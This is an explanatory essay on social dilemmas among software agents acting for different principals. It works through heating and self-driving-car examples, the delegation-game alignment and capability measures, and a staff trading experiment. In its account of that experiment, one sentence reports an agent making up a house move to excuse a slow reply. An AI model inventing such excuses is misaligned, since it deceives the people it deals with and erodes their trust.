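# Social dilemmas among AI agents that act for different people

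## Principals, agents and who affects whom

Software agents make decisions for people. A heating controller chooses when to warm a home, a navigation system chooses a car's route, and programs built on language models buy and negotiate for their owners. When several people or organisations each rely on such an agent, each agent's actions affect what the other owners get, and the joint result can be bad for all of them even though every agent did as its owner wished. Game theorists call this conflict between individual and common interest a social dilemma. They studied it among people, firms and states long before anyone could delegate decisions to software, and most of the tools for studying it among agents come from that earlier work.

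A *principal* is a person or organisation that an agent acts for and answers to. An *agent* is a software system that makes decisions for one or more principals. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, use the word for a machine, including hardware, that does tasks people used to do. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, treat principal and agent as a duo in which the principal stays accountable for what the pair does, and becomes more accountable as the agent becomes more autonomous.

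A *bystander* is someone who is affected by an agent's decision but has no authority over that agent. The closest concept in the literature is a stakeholder who is not a principal. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient transfer, in which the nurse and the physician make decisions but the patient usually does not, despite having the most at stake. The same person can be a principal of one agent and a bystander to another. For example, a man with his own heating agent is still a bystander to his neighbour's.

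Finally, a *norm* is a shared rule about what people must, may or must not do in a situation. Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish norms, which are expectations that people have of one another, from values, which motivate a person from within. In their account, someone may break a norm and offer a justification. "No heating after eleven at night" is a norm in many shared houses, whereas caring more about warmth than money is a ranking of values.

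### The prisoner's dilemma in two flats

Suppose Ana and Ben live in two flats that share one heat pump, and they split its bill equally. Each has a heating agent, and every morning each agent requests either moderate or full heat. If both request moderate heat, the pump runs efficiently and both flats are warm enough at low cost. If only one requests full heat, that flat becomes very comfortable while the other stays cold, though its occupant still pays half the bill. If both request full heat, an expensive electric back-up heater switches on and the higher bill offsets most of the benefit of the comfort. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for Ana (first) and Ben (second).

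| | Ben's agent: moderate | Ben's agent: full |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent: moderate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana's agent: full** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben's agent requests moderate heat, Ana gets 5 if her agent requests full heat and 3 if it requests moderate. If Ben's agent requests full heat, she gets 1 if her agent also requests full heat and 0 if it requests moderate. Full heat is better for her either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for Ben, so both agents request full heat and each person gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both agents had requested moderate heat.

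This is the prisoner's dilemma, with moderate heat as "cooperate" and full heat as "defect". Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, label the payoffs with four letters: T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (here 5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. They add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that the pair does better by cooperating than by having one side exploit the other.

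A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In the table, only 1, 1 qualifies, because whoever switches alone drops to 0. From 3, 3, either person gains by switching to full heat, and from 5, 0 or 0, 5, the person with 0 gains by switching. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement, but moving from 5, 0 to 3, 3 is not, because Ana loses 2. The equilibrium is the only cell from which a Pareto improvement exists, so it is the only outcome that both people would agree to leave.

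*Welfare* is a single number that combines what all the parties get, by default their sum or average. By the sum, mutual cooperation scores 6, the lopsided outcomes 5 and mutual defection 2. The sum does not depend on who gets what, and Xu and colleagues object that a strict version of it could require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They prefer to add the logarithms of the payoffs, which ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the payoffs. Multiplication gives 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the lopsided outcomes, which fall from second place to last. However, adding 1 to every payoff in the table moves the lopsided outcomes back to second, with 6 against 4 for mutual defection. A product only makes sense if zero has a definite meaning, which is hard to establish for something like comfort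 in a flat.

The prisoner's dilemma is one kind of *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that is worse for the group. Defecting may be the best choice for two reasons. One is greed, when defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating (T > R). The other is fear, when cooperating with a defector gives a lower payoff than defecting too (P > S). Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the standard games this way. Chicken involves only greed, the Stag Hunt only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma both. If the 5 in the heating table were a 2, the flats' game would be a Stag Hunt. Both agents requesting moderate heat would then be an equilibrium, and the remaining danger would be that each person doubts the other.

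### Why obedience leaves the dilemma in place

The argument so far has not assumed that any agent misbehaves. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for another person serves their own interests instead. Suppose engineers solved that problem completely for heating agents. Ana's and Ben's agents would then know exactly what their principals want and would do it, which in this table means requesting full heat. Better obedience therefore makes the outcome 1, 1 more likely. How well an agent serves its principal is a different quantity from how well a group of agents cooperates, so the two need separate measures.

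Ana can tell her agent to request moderate heat, and an obedient agent will do it, but Ana then faces the choice in the table herself when she decides what to tell it. If Ben has told his agent to request full heat, her payoff is 0. The situation would be different if Ana cared about Ben's comfort for its own sake, but then the numbers in the table would be wrong, because a payoff is supposed to include everything the person cares about.

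Repetition is a better solution, because Ana and Ben share the heat pump every morning. Baumann lists direct reciprocity, in which each side answers defection with defection, as one way cooperation becomes stable. Suppose each agent requests moderate heat until the other requests full heat, and then requests full heat every morning after that. An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 each morning afterwards, instead of 3 every morning. If the chance of another morning is one half, both choices have an expected total of 6. If the chance is higher, cooperating gives more. So two neighbours who expect to stay may need no outside help, provided each can see what the other's agent did and neither mistakes a fault in the pump for a defection.

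The larger version of this disagreement is about whether research should concentrate on making one system serve one person. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which is about the risk of human extinction, argue that such research is not enough because the case of one person and one system does not last. Outsiders will want a share in the control of a powerful system, its creators may disagree over how to use it, and both its makers and their rivals have reasons to produce more copies. They acknowledge the optimistic view that people with obedient systems will coordinate by ordinary means, as states did when they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 14 years after scientists found that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. They contrast this with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which the trading algorithms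 of competing firms interacted. They do not claim to know which precedent will fit, and conclude only that it is wise to prepare. Both are analogies, but a treaty that took 14 years offers little reassurance where agents act faster than their principals can talk to each other.

### Three structures and the delegation map

The people who instruct an agent may not be the people its decisions affect. The *delegation map* records which principals instruct which agents. Critch and Krueger divide delegation into four types, giving the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. In multi/single delegation, for example, several people instruct one system. An institution can count as a single human if it is united enough for a system to treat it as one, though Critch and Krueger call it an open question when an institution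 meets that condition.

The *structure* of a case, by contrast, depends on who affects whom. In a one-to-one structure, there are two principals, and each one's agent makes decisions that affect the other, as with Ana and Ben. In a one-to-many structure, one agent's decision affects many people who have a claim on it, whether they are the agent's principals or bystanders. An agent that controls the thermostat in a shared house is in this position. In a many-to-many structure, the decisions of many agents jointly determine what all their principals get, as when the homes on a street share an electricity grid and each home's agent decides when to run the heating.

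| Heating case | Who instructs which agent | Delegation | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flats, one heat pump | Ana and Ben each instruct their own | multi/multi | one-to-one |
| Shared house, one thermostat | All housemates instruct the same one | multi/single | one-to-many |
| The same house, run by a landlord | The landlord alone | single/single | one-to-many |
| Street of homes on one grid | Each household instructs its own | multi/multi | many-to-many |

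The two flats and the street have the same type of delegation but different structures. In the shared house, the structure stays the same across both versions and the delegation changes. If a landlord alone controls the thermostat, the tenants are as warm or cold as before, but they are now bystanders, and the agent will not turn up the heat at their request unless the landlord allows it.

The number of households on the street also matters. Suppose there are 100 homes, and running the heating at the evening peak is worth 2 to the household that does it but costs every household, including that one, 0.05 in higher charges. A household gains 1.95 by running at the peak, whatever the rest do. But if all 100 do it, each gets 2 minus 5, a loss of 3, whereas each would have had 0 if all had waited. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, in which the users of a shared resource ruin it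 by each doing what is best for themselves. Reciprocity might help Ana and Ben, but it is weak here. A household that wants to punish one selfish neighbour can only do that by running at the peak as well, which costs the other 98 households as much as it costs the selfish one.

These three labels are a way to sort cases, not established terms. Murukannaiah and colleagues come closest when they write that agents act for principals and affect principals "in many-to-many relationships". But their phrase covers both representing and affecting, and they use "one-to-one" only to simplify a diagram. Critch and Krueger count those who delegate, so their four types leave out bystanders. Neither set of terms sorts cases purely by who affects whom.

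### When people rank values differently

*Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) uses the term *multiple-user social dilemma* for situations in which a system's stakeholders rank values differently, or in which norms conflict. The prisoner's dilemma does not contain this difficulty. The paper's everyday example is a smart home agent that has to decide when to turn on the heating in a shared home.

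Murukannaiah and colleagues distinguish three forms of conflict, all of which can arise in a shared house. Norms may conflict with each other, as when one house rule forbids heating at night and another requires that guests be comfortable. A norm may conflict with a user's values, as when the ban on night heating affects a housemate who works late and puts health above thrift. Two users' values may also conflict, as when one values warmth and the other a low bill. Woodgate (2023), in *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences*, repeats these three and adds situations with no outright conflict, where an agent must still weigh several people's preferences fairly. Agents can also create dilemmas themselves, since dilemmas arise "when values are misjudged", as Woodgate and Ajmeri write in *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems* (2022).

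This idea is wider than the social dilemma of game theory. In the two flats, everyone agrees that 3, 3 is better than 1, 1, and the difficulty is reaching it. But if one housemate wants 18 degrees and another wants 22, and each degree away from the preferred temperature is a loss, then any change between those temperatures makes one of them worse off. No Pareto improvement is available, and nobody has defected. The housemates lack an agreed way to trade one person's comfort against another's.

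Woodgate and Ajmeri propose to settle such cases with principles from moral philosophy, turned into rules that software can apply. They find that applying any of the principles they reviewed requires first defining welfare. In a simulation of a smart heating scenario, Woodgate found that maximin, which favours the person who is worst off, raised payoffs the most, while an egalitarian rule spread resources most fairly. This suggests that designers need to decide what to measure before they can say which rule is better. She calls the results preliminary, and they come from one model in which each person's ranking of values stayed fixed.

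### What a mechanism can change

A *mechanism* is a rule that someone has chosen to bring about a better outcome. It sets which choices are open, what people or agents report, who decides and who pays whom. Baumann describes mechanism design as changing the structure of the dilemma where reciprocity and social norms are too weak, and gives the police and the courts as examples. The designer can change five things.

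The bluntest approach is to restrict the available choices. A cap on morning heat removes the "full" row and column from Ana and Ben's table, which ends the dilemma, but it also prevents Ben from using full heat on the morning when he is ill and needs it.

A gentler approach is to change what each agent reports and what it can see of the others. Its effect depends on why people defect. If they defect only out of fear, a believable message that the other agent will request moderate heat is enough to prevent it. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a message changes nothing by itself, because Ana still gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting against someone whose promise she believes.

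A decision rule settles who chooses. Each agent may decide alone, one controller may decide for both flats, or the residents may vote.

A *transfer* is a payment or share of reward that passes from one party to another, changing their payoffs and so what each prefers to do. Suppose anyone whose agent requests full heat owes the neighbour 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector also yields 2.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection, where the two debts cancel. Moderate heat is then the dominant strategy for both, and if both choose it, neither pays.

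All of this presumes some means of enforcing the rule on people and agents. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe a driver who waits for a parking space and blocks the cars behind. The driver would let them pass if the other drivers could credibly commit to not taking the space, but without that commitment everyone waits. Enforcement also takes somebody's time or money, and Baumann notes that this often creates a second free-riding problem, since each person would rather leave the punishing to others. In the example of the two flats, someone has to read the meter and collect the 2.5.

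## Two cars choosing routes for two passengers

Ana's and Ben's heating agents did exactly what their principals wanted. Real agents often do not, and when several of them produce a bad result together, it can be hard to tell whether they misjudged their principals' wishes or failed to work with each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these two explanations with a model called a *delegation game*. Only the agents make choices in this game, and two payoff tables with the same rows and columns show the results. One table shows what each agent gets from every combination of choices, and the other shows what each agent's principal gets.

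Sourbut and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger, and two routes, the motorway (A, for "Autobahn") and the beachfront (B). As in the two flats, each principal has their own agent, whose choice also affects the other principal. A car gets 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both take the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Two cars on the motorway therefore get 6 − 3 = 3 each, and two on the beachfront get 2 − 2 = 0 each. These match the published payoffs.

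| Cars' payoffs (car 1, car 2) | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If car 2 takes the motorway, car 1 gets 3 by joining it and 2 by taking the beachfront. If car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1 gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the beachfront. The motorway is therefore better for car 1 either way, and the same is true for car 2, so both take it and get 3 each. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, since both cars would be worse off if both switched to the beachfront. Only splitting up raises their average payoff, from 3 to 4, but then the car on the motorway gets 6 and the car on the beachfront gets 2.

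Tossing a coin for the motorway removes that unfairness, because each car then gets 4 on average. Both cars have to see the same coin. If each tossed its own, they would pick the same route half the time and average only 2.75, less than the 3 they each get when both take the motorway. The car that loses the toss also has to keep to the result, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by taking the motorway anyway.

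Sourbut and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff. The cars' *maximal welfare* is 4, the highest average of any outcome. Their *ideal welfare* is 6, the average if each car could have its favourite outcome at the same time. The cars cannot reach 6 even if they cooperate, because there is only one empty motorway.

### What the passengers want

The cars' payoffs reflect speed and comfort. The passengers have tastes of their own.

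| Passengers' payoffs (passenger 1, passenger 2) | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: motorway** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

Both passengers would most like car 1 to take the beachfront and car 2 to take the motorway. They would then get 4 and 6, an average of 5. But both cars take the motorway, so the passengers get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5.

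There are two ways to improve on this. If the cars learned to toss a coin, the passengers would get 3.5 and 4.5 on average, because the wrong car would end up on the beachfront half the time. If each car instead adopted its own passenger's payoffs, the outcome with 4 and 6 would be an equilibrium without a coin toss. The opposite split, with 3 for each passenger, would also be an equilibrium, and the cars could get stuck there because neither could gain by switching alone. Perfect obedience of this kind led to the bad outcome in the two flats, but here it is the more valuable of the two improvements.

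Sourbut and colleagues distinguish failures of *control*, in which an agent does not act as its principal would want, from failures of *cooperation*, in which agents do not reach a good joint outcome even though each serves its principal. Either failure can come from what the agents want (alignment) or from what they can do (capabilities). Car 1 takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the sea view, which is a control failure due to alignment. If a car took the beachfront because it could not work out the best route, that would be a control failure due to capabilities. Congestion is a cooperation failure, and it may be due to capabilities, if the cars cannot plan and communicate well enough, or to alignment, if both want the motorway to themselves.

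### The four measures

*Individual alignment* compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. The raw numbers are no use for this, because doubling all of a person's payoffs, or adding ten to each, leaves that person's preferences unchanged. Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from each set of payoffs to centre it, and then divide by its size. After that, two sets of payoffs are identical exactly when they express the same preferences, and the distance between them means something:

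IAᵢ = 1 − ½ × distance(principal i, agent i)

Alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. In their worked example, they subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoff from each set, divide by the largest absolute value that remains, and use the largest gap in any cell as the distance. The payoffs here are listed in this order: both cars on the motorway, only car 1 on the motorway, only car 2 on the motorway, both on the beachfront. Car 1's payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0 become 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, while passenger 1's payoffs of 2, 3, 4 and 3 become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, in the outcome that this passenger likes best, so the pair's alignment is 1 − ½ × 4/3 = ⅓. Car 2 and its passenger never differ by more than ⅓, so their alignment is 5/6.

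These values depend on the yardstick. Sourbut and colleagues chose this one for its simple arithmetic and warn that it can rate two sets of preferences as fully opposed when they are not. With the yardstick from their experiments, which centres on the mean and uses straight-line distance, the same two pairs score 0.24 and 0.90. The ranking stays the same, but a score of ⅓ has little meaning on its own.

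*Individual capability* is about how well an agent pursues its own payoffs, whatever they are. Given what the others do, it measures how far the agent gets from its worst available payoff towards its best:

ICᵢ = (payoff reached − worst available) ÷ (best available − worst available)

When car 2 is on the motorway, car 1 gets 3 if it also takes the motorway and 2 if it doesn't. If it takes the motorway nine times out of ten, it averages 2.9 and has a capability of 0.9. Capability doesn't depend on what the passenger wants, so a car can have high capability and still choose a route its passenger doesn't want.

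*Collective alignment* measures how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. Sourbut and colleagues imagine an extra agent that cares only about the welfare of the whole group, and measure how far each real agent is from it. An agent with larger payoffs counts for more, with aᵢ standing for the size of agent i's payoffs after centring:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (aᵢ ÷ Σⱼ aⱼ) × distance(group, agent i)

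Both cars' payoffs have a size of 3, so the group's preferences are the average of the cars' normalised payoffs: 0, ⅓, ⅓ and −1. Each car is ⅔ away from this average, and their collective alignment is ⅓. The same calculation gives a collective alignment of ⅝ for the passengers, who agree with each other more than their cars do.

*Collective capability* measures how much of the available gain the agents capture beyond what selfish play would give them. The starting point is the worst Nash equilibrium, an idea that Sourbut and colleagues take from the "price of anarchy", a standard measure of how much welfare selfish behaviour costs. For agents that make no individual mistakes,

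CC = (welfare the agents are sure to reach − welfare in the worst equilibrium) ÷ (maximal welfare − welfare in the worst equilibrium)

The measure is (3 − 3) ÷ (4 − 3) = 0 if both cars always take the motorway, and 1 if they reliably follow the coin. When agents make mistakes, the numerator starts instead from the worst outcome that those mistakes allow. The measure does not depend on whether the agents cooperate through promises, messages, norms, contracts or some other means. Sourbut and colleagues decided against making the shared coin part of the game, by adding choices such as "follow the coin" to the table, because this would mix up what the agents want with how well they work together. They accept that the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma is defect, but think that agents with better means of cooperating would not be in one.

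Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent. Whatever values three of them take, the fourth can have any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. A high score on one therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on the others.

### When perfect control is not enough

The paper's second lemma shows how much welfare two principals can lose even when their agents share their preferences exactly and never make a mistake. If both agents cooperate, each gets 1 − x/2. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both defect, each gets x/2. For any x between 0 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection is its only equilibrium. With x = 0.01, the principals get 0.005 each instead of 0.995. As a share of the distance between ideal welfare (1) and the average if everyone got their worst payoff (0), the loss is 1 − x, or 99%. In Ana and Ben's table, the same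 calculation gives (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 0), or 40%.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) sums up this problem as "alignment does not compose". It draws on several studies, including one that compares single agents with groups of agents, all built on models trained to follow the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The paper concedes that none of these studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a sceptic could blame any bad group behaviour on flaws in the individual agents. That objection doesn't apply to the lemma, which assumes perfect alignment from the start. But the lemma only proves that such games exist and doesn't show how often agents will encounter them.

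The fourth lemma shows that it is not enough for agents to have similar preferences to one another, using a version of a game called the Traveller's Dilemma. Two agents each choose a step on a ladder with, say, nine steps. If both choose the top step, each gets 0.9. If both choose the next one, each gets 0.8, and so on down to 0.1 at the bottom. An agent that chooses exactly one step below the other gets slightly more than it would by matching it. For example, if one agent chooses the top step and the other chooses the step below, the lower one gets 1 and the higher one gets 0.7. If they are further apart, both get 0. Each agent therefore gains by going one step below any shared step except the bottom one. Both choosing the bottom step is the only equilibrium, and it wastes 80% of the possible range of welfare.

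On a ladder with 99 steps, the waste is 98%, even though the two agents' payoffs differ by at most 0.03 in every outcome. As the number of steps grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1. The agents agree almost completely about which outcomes are good, but each can always gain a little by undercutting the other, and repeated undercutting adds up to a large loss for both.

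Small mistakes can reduce welfare as much as small temptations can. In another of the paper's games, two agents get 1 each if both choose A. If one chooses B while the other chooses A, the first gets 0.99 and the second gets 0.01. If both choose B, each gets 0.0099, and an agent that switched to A would get only 0.01. (A third choice always gives 0 to the agent that makes it, which sets the bottom of the scale.) When both choose B, each gets 99% of what it could get given the other's choice, so each has an individual capability of 0.99, but almost all the welfare is lost. Sourbut and colleagues add that small mistakes cause only small losses in many games, because every near-equilibrium in them lies close to a true equilibrium.

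The paper's third proposition is that if agents have perfect individual and collective capabilities and perfect individual alignment, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse. The outcome is guaranteed to have the highest welfare only if the ratio between the size of a principal's payoffs and the size of its agent's payoffs is also the same for every principal-agent pair.

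Suppose two cars have to decide which of them gets the only fast lane, which is worth 1 to passenger 1 and 3 to passenger 2. Car 2 also values the lane at 3, but the maker of car 1 has set its scale so that the lane counts as 10. Each car has the same preferences as its passenger, and the cars cooperate perfectly to maximise the total of their own values. They therefore give the lane to car 1, and the passengers get a total of 1 instead of 3. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, because any change would make passenger 1 worse off, but the cars have given passenger 1 too much weight.

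This is a serious gap, because a machine's payoffs have no natural scale. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's welfare may be a meaningless idea, and they suggest a way to do without it. Any way of cooperating without waste amounts to maximising some weighted sum of payoffs, so one can ask what weights the agents' behaviour implies. The weights might come from the principals' instructions, from exchange rates between goods, or from how much each party can produce with a given resource. None of these sources guarantees fair weights. Sourbut and colleagues' claim that the four measures are together sufficient for good outcomes relies on perfect collective alignment, which makes the weights irrelevant because everyone wants the same thing. If the principals disagree, someone has to decide how much weight each of them gets.

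### A bound on what the passengers can lose

The main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals' welfare falls short of its maximum. Let pᵢ be the size of principal i's payoffs after centring and aᵢ the size of its agent's. Let w⋆ be the agents' maximal welfare, w₀ their welfare in the worst equilibrium, and wₑ their welfare in the worst outcome that their individual mistakes allow. With n principals,

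shortfall ≤ (4K/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(w₀ − wₑ) + r(1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) + R

The proof starts from the gap between the principals' best outcome and the one that the agents reach, and replaces the principals' payoffs with the agents'. The first term accounts for the error this introduces. Misalignment can distort the value of both the outcome reached and the better one missed, and the constant K converts distances into payoffs. The rest is the agents' own shortfall, which the proof splits at the worst equilibrium. The part below it comes from individual mistakes, and the part above it from missing cooperation. The number r converts the agents' units into the principals' and lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios pᵢ/aᵢ. The remainder R covers the error from using one conversion rate for everybody. With a suitable r, R is zero if all the ratios are equal or if the agents are perfectly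 aligned with each other.

For the cars, the ratios are ⅓ and 1. When both cars take the motorway, with r = ⅔ and the earlier simple yardstick (K = 1), the terms are as follows.

| Term | Source of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (4K/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | Agents want something different from their principals | 2.33 |
| r(w₀ − wₑ) | Agents make individual mistakes | 0 |
| r(1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) | Agents miss gains from cooperation | 0.67 |
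| R | Agents' payoffs have different scales from their principals' | 0.67 |

The total is 3.67, and the passengers' true shortfall is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the bound holds. But the worst outcome in the passengers' table, with both cars on the beachfront, is only 3.5 short of the best, so the bound rules out no outcomes in this example. It is useful for showing which quantities a designer has to reduce. Misalignment makes up 2.33 of the 3.67, with 1.33 from car 1 and 1 from car 2. Car 2 is much better aligned, but it still adds this much because its passenger's payoffs are three times as large.

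Another inequality uses collective alignment (CA) to limit the gap between ideal and maximal welfare to at most (K/n) Σ aᵢ × (1 − CA). For the cars, this limit is 3 × ⅔ = 2, which equals the actual gap between 6 and 4. For the passengers, the limit is 0.75, but the actual gap is zero because they share a favourite outcome. So high collective alignment guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when collective alignment is low.

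The worked example also shows that, when control is poor, it is hard to predict how well the principals will do from how well their agents cooperate. If the cars capture exactly half of the available gain, reaching an average of 3.5, the passengers' average can be anywhere from 0.44 to 2.25 below its maximum of 5, based on the paper's figures converted from sums to averages. The large losses occur when car 1 mostly gets the motorway.

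### Random games and the problem of measurement

Sourbut and colleagues checked their results on computer-generated games. They varied each of the four measures in turn, in steps from 0 to 1, and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random delegation games with about ten outcomes each, found every outcome that the chosen capabilities allowed, and recorded the principals' average welfare over those outcomes. Welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which they attributed to coordination being easy in such small games.

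They repeated the exercise with games of up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1. The pattern persisted, but the bounds were looser in larger games and at lower values of the fixed measures. Another 100,000 simulated games supported the point about weights. When one principal's ratio differed from the others', principals could lose welfare even though the agents were perfectly aligned with them and had no shortfall of their own.

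These experiments contain no cars, learning or language models. The program selects outcomes using the definitions of the measures, so we should expect welfare to rise with those measures. The results show how strong the effects are in random games, which may be quite unlike the situations people delegate to software. The program leaves out randomised strategies because no method can find all the relevant equilibria in large games.

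Applying the measures to real systems requires estimating them from behaviour. In 100 random games of various sizes, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capabilities. An observer can estimate alignment just by comparing the agents' payoffs with the principals' in a sample of outcomes. Capabilities depend on what the agents could have achieved but did not, which an observer may never see. Watching agents together also reveals little about how each would do alone, and vice versa.

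The paper's partial solution assumes that no payoff is negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. Dividing the lowest welfare they reach together by the highest then gives an upper limit on their collective capability. This limit can be far too high. If the two cars always take the motorway together, the observer computes 3 ÷ 3 = 1, the score for perfect cooperation, when the true value is 0. Even if the data included every outcome at or above the worst equilibrium, as the proof requires, the estimate would be 3 ÷ 4.

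Even the easier half of the task requires the observer to know the payoffs. A company can log which route a car took, but it is harder to measure how much the passenger would have enjoyed the sea view.

### One agent each, and principals who stay out

The model matches principals and agents one to one. In terms of the delegation map, this excludes the shared thermostat and a firm that sends several agents into the same market. The model also leaves out bystanders, such as a pedestrian on the beachfront who has to breathe the exhaust. Individual alignment compares each agent with its principal, and the welfare measure includes only principals.

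Each game is also in strategic form, meaning that all agents choose once and at the same time. In theory, a longer interaction fits this form if each complete plan of action counts as a single choice, but the payoff table soon becomes enormous. Sourbut and colleagues suggest moving to Markov games, in which agents act repeatedly and their actions change the situation they face next. This would bring the model closer to how many learning agents operate.

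Finally, the principals take no actions, so they cannot override their cars, change the settings or choose a different car after seeing what the neighbour bought. That last kind of strategic choice has its own literature. Work from 2026 relaxes some of these assumptions in other frameworks, without building on the four measures. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents across organisations, allows each principal to have several agents and requires only that no principal has authority over another's. It has no measure of welfare, but it points out that each principal must be able to check afterwards which agent decided what, a practical need that the payoff tables don't show. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) lets people in a negotiation game decide whether to delegate, and compares this with giving them an AI adviser or coach.

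*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) comes closest to adding active principals. Each principal tells its agent what it wants and may lie to get a better result. The paper distinguishes unrestricted regret, which compares the agent's action with the best possible action, from within-range regret, which compares it with the best action any instruction could have produced. Only within-range regret determines whether a principal gains by lying. Suppose car 1 takes the motorway whatever its passenger says. If car 2 is also on the motorway, passenger 1 gets 2 instead of 4, so unrestricted regret is 2. Within-range regret is 0 because no instruction would have helped, so the passenger has no reason to lie.

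In 60,000 random games in which players were unsure of each other's preferences, within-range regret averaged 1.17, compared with 1.64 for unrestricted regret, and was the lower of the two 58% of the time. An agent's poor performance is therefore an unreliable sign that its principal has a motive to misreport. If passengers can gain by misdescribing their tastes, a car that matches its instructions perfectly may also score badly, through no fault of its own, on individual alignment, one of the measures used by Sourbut and colleagues.

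## Agents that buy, sell and swap for their owners

Money makes some comparisons easier. Someone who pays $30 for a lamp shows that it is worth at least $30 to them, whereas nobody could say how much the passenger would have enjoyed the sea view. A sale is also one-to-one, since one principal owns something, another may want it, and each has an agent.

Suppose Ana would sell her old bicycle for $40 or more and Ben would pay up to $70 for it. Economists call these limits reservation prices. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off and creates $30 of value, and the price determines how they share it. Each agent can therefore gain by pretending that its owner's limit is tougher than it is. But if Ana's agent insists on $60 and Ben's refuses to go above $50, there is no sale and the $30 is lost.

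The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe choosing to use such an agent as a trade-off between the quality of its decisions and the effort it saves. How favorable the trade-off is depends on how capable the agent is, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has measured this in two experiments.

### A week of trading in one office

*Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran for 69 volunteers from its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. Each volunteer had a budget of $100 and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

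The agents traded on Slack, an office messaging service. A program picked them in random order, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary English without a fixed protocol, and they never checked with their owners before agreeing to anything. Anthropic does not recommend this for real deployments.

The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items, and the owners then met to hand over the goods. In the survey afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service. In one mishap, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In another, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog made up a house move to explain its slow reply.

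Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants did not know which one until they had completed the survey. Because many people had Opus in one market and Haiku in another, Anthropic could compare how the same person did with each.

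| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The second result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the others meet it. The price differences are large for a market in which the median price was $12. A folding bicycle in need of repair went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

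The price differences show who gained from the trades, but they don't show that better agents made the whole market more valuable, because every extra dollar for a seller came from a buyer. The additional deals may have created new value, or Opus agents may have taken business from Haiku agents. Anthropic also warns that the agents chose which deals to pursue, so the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

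### A disadvantage that people did not notice

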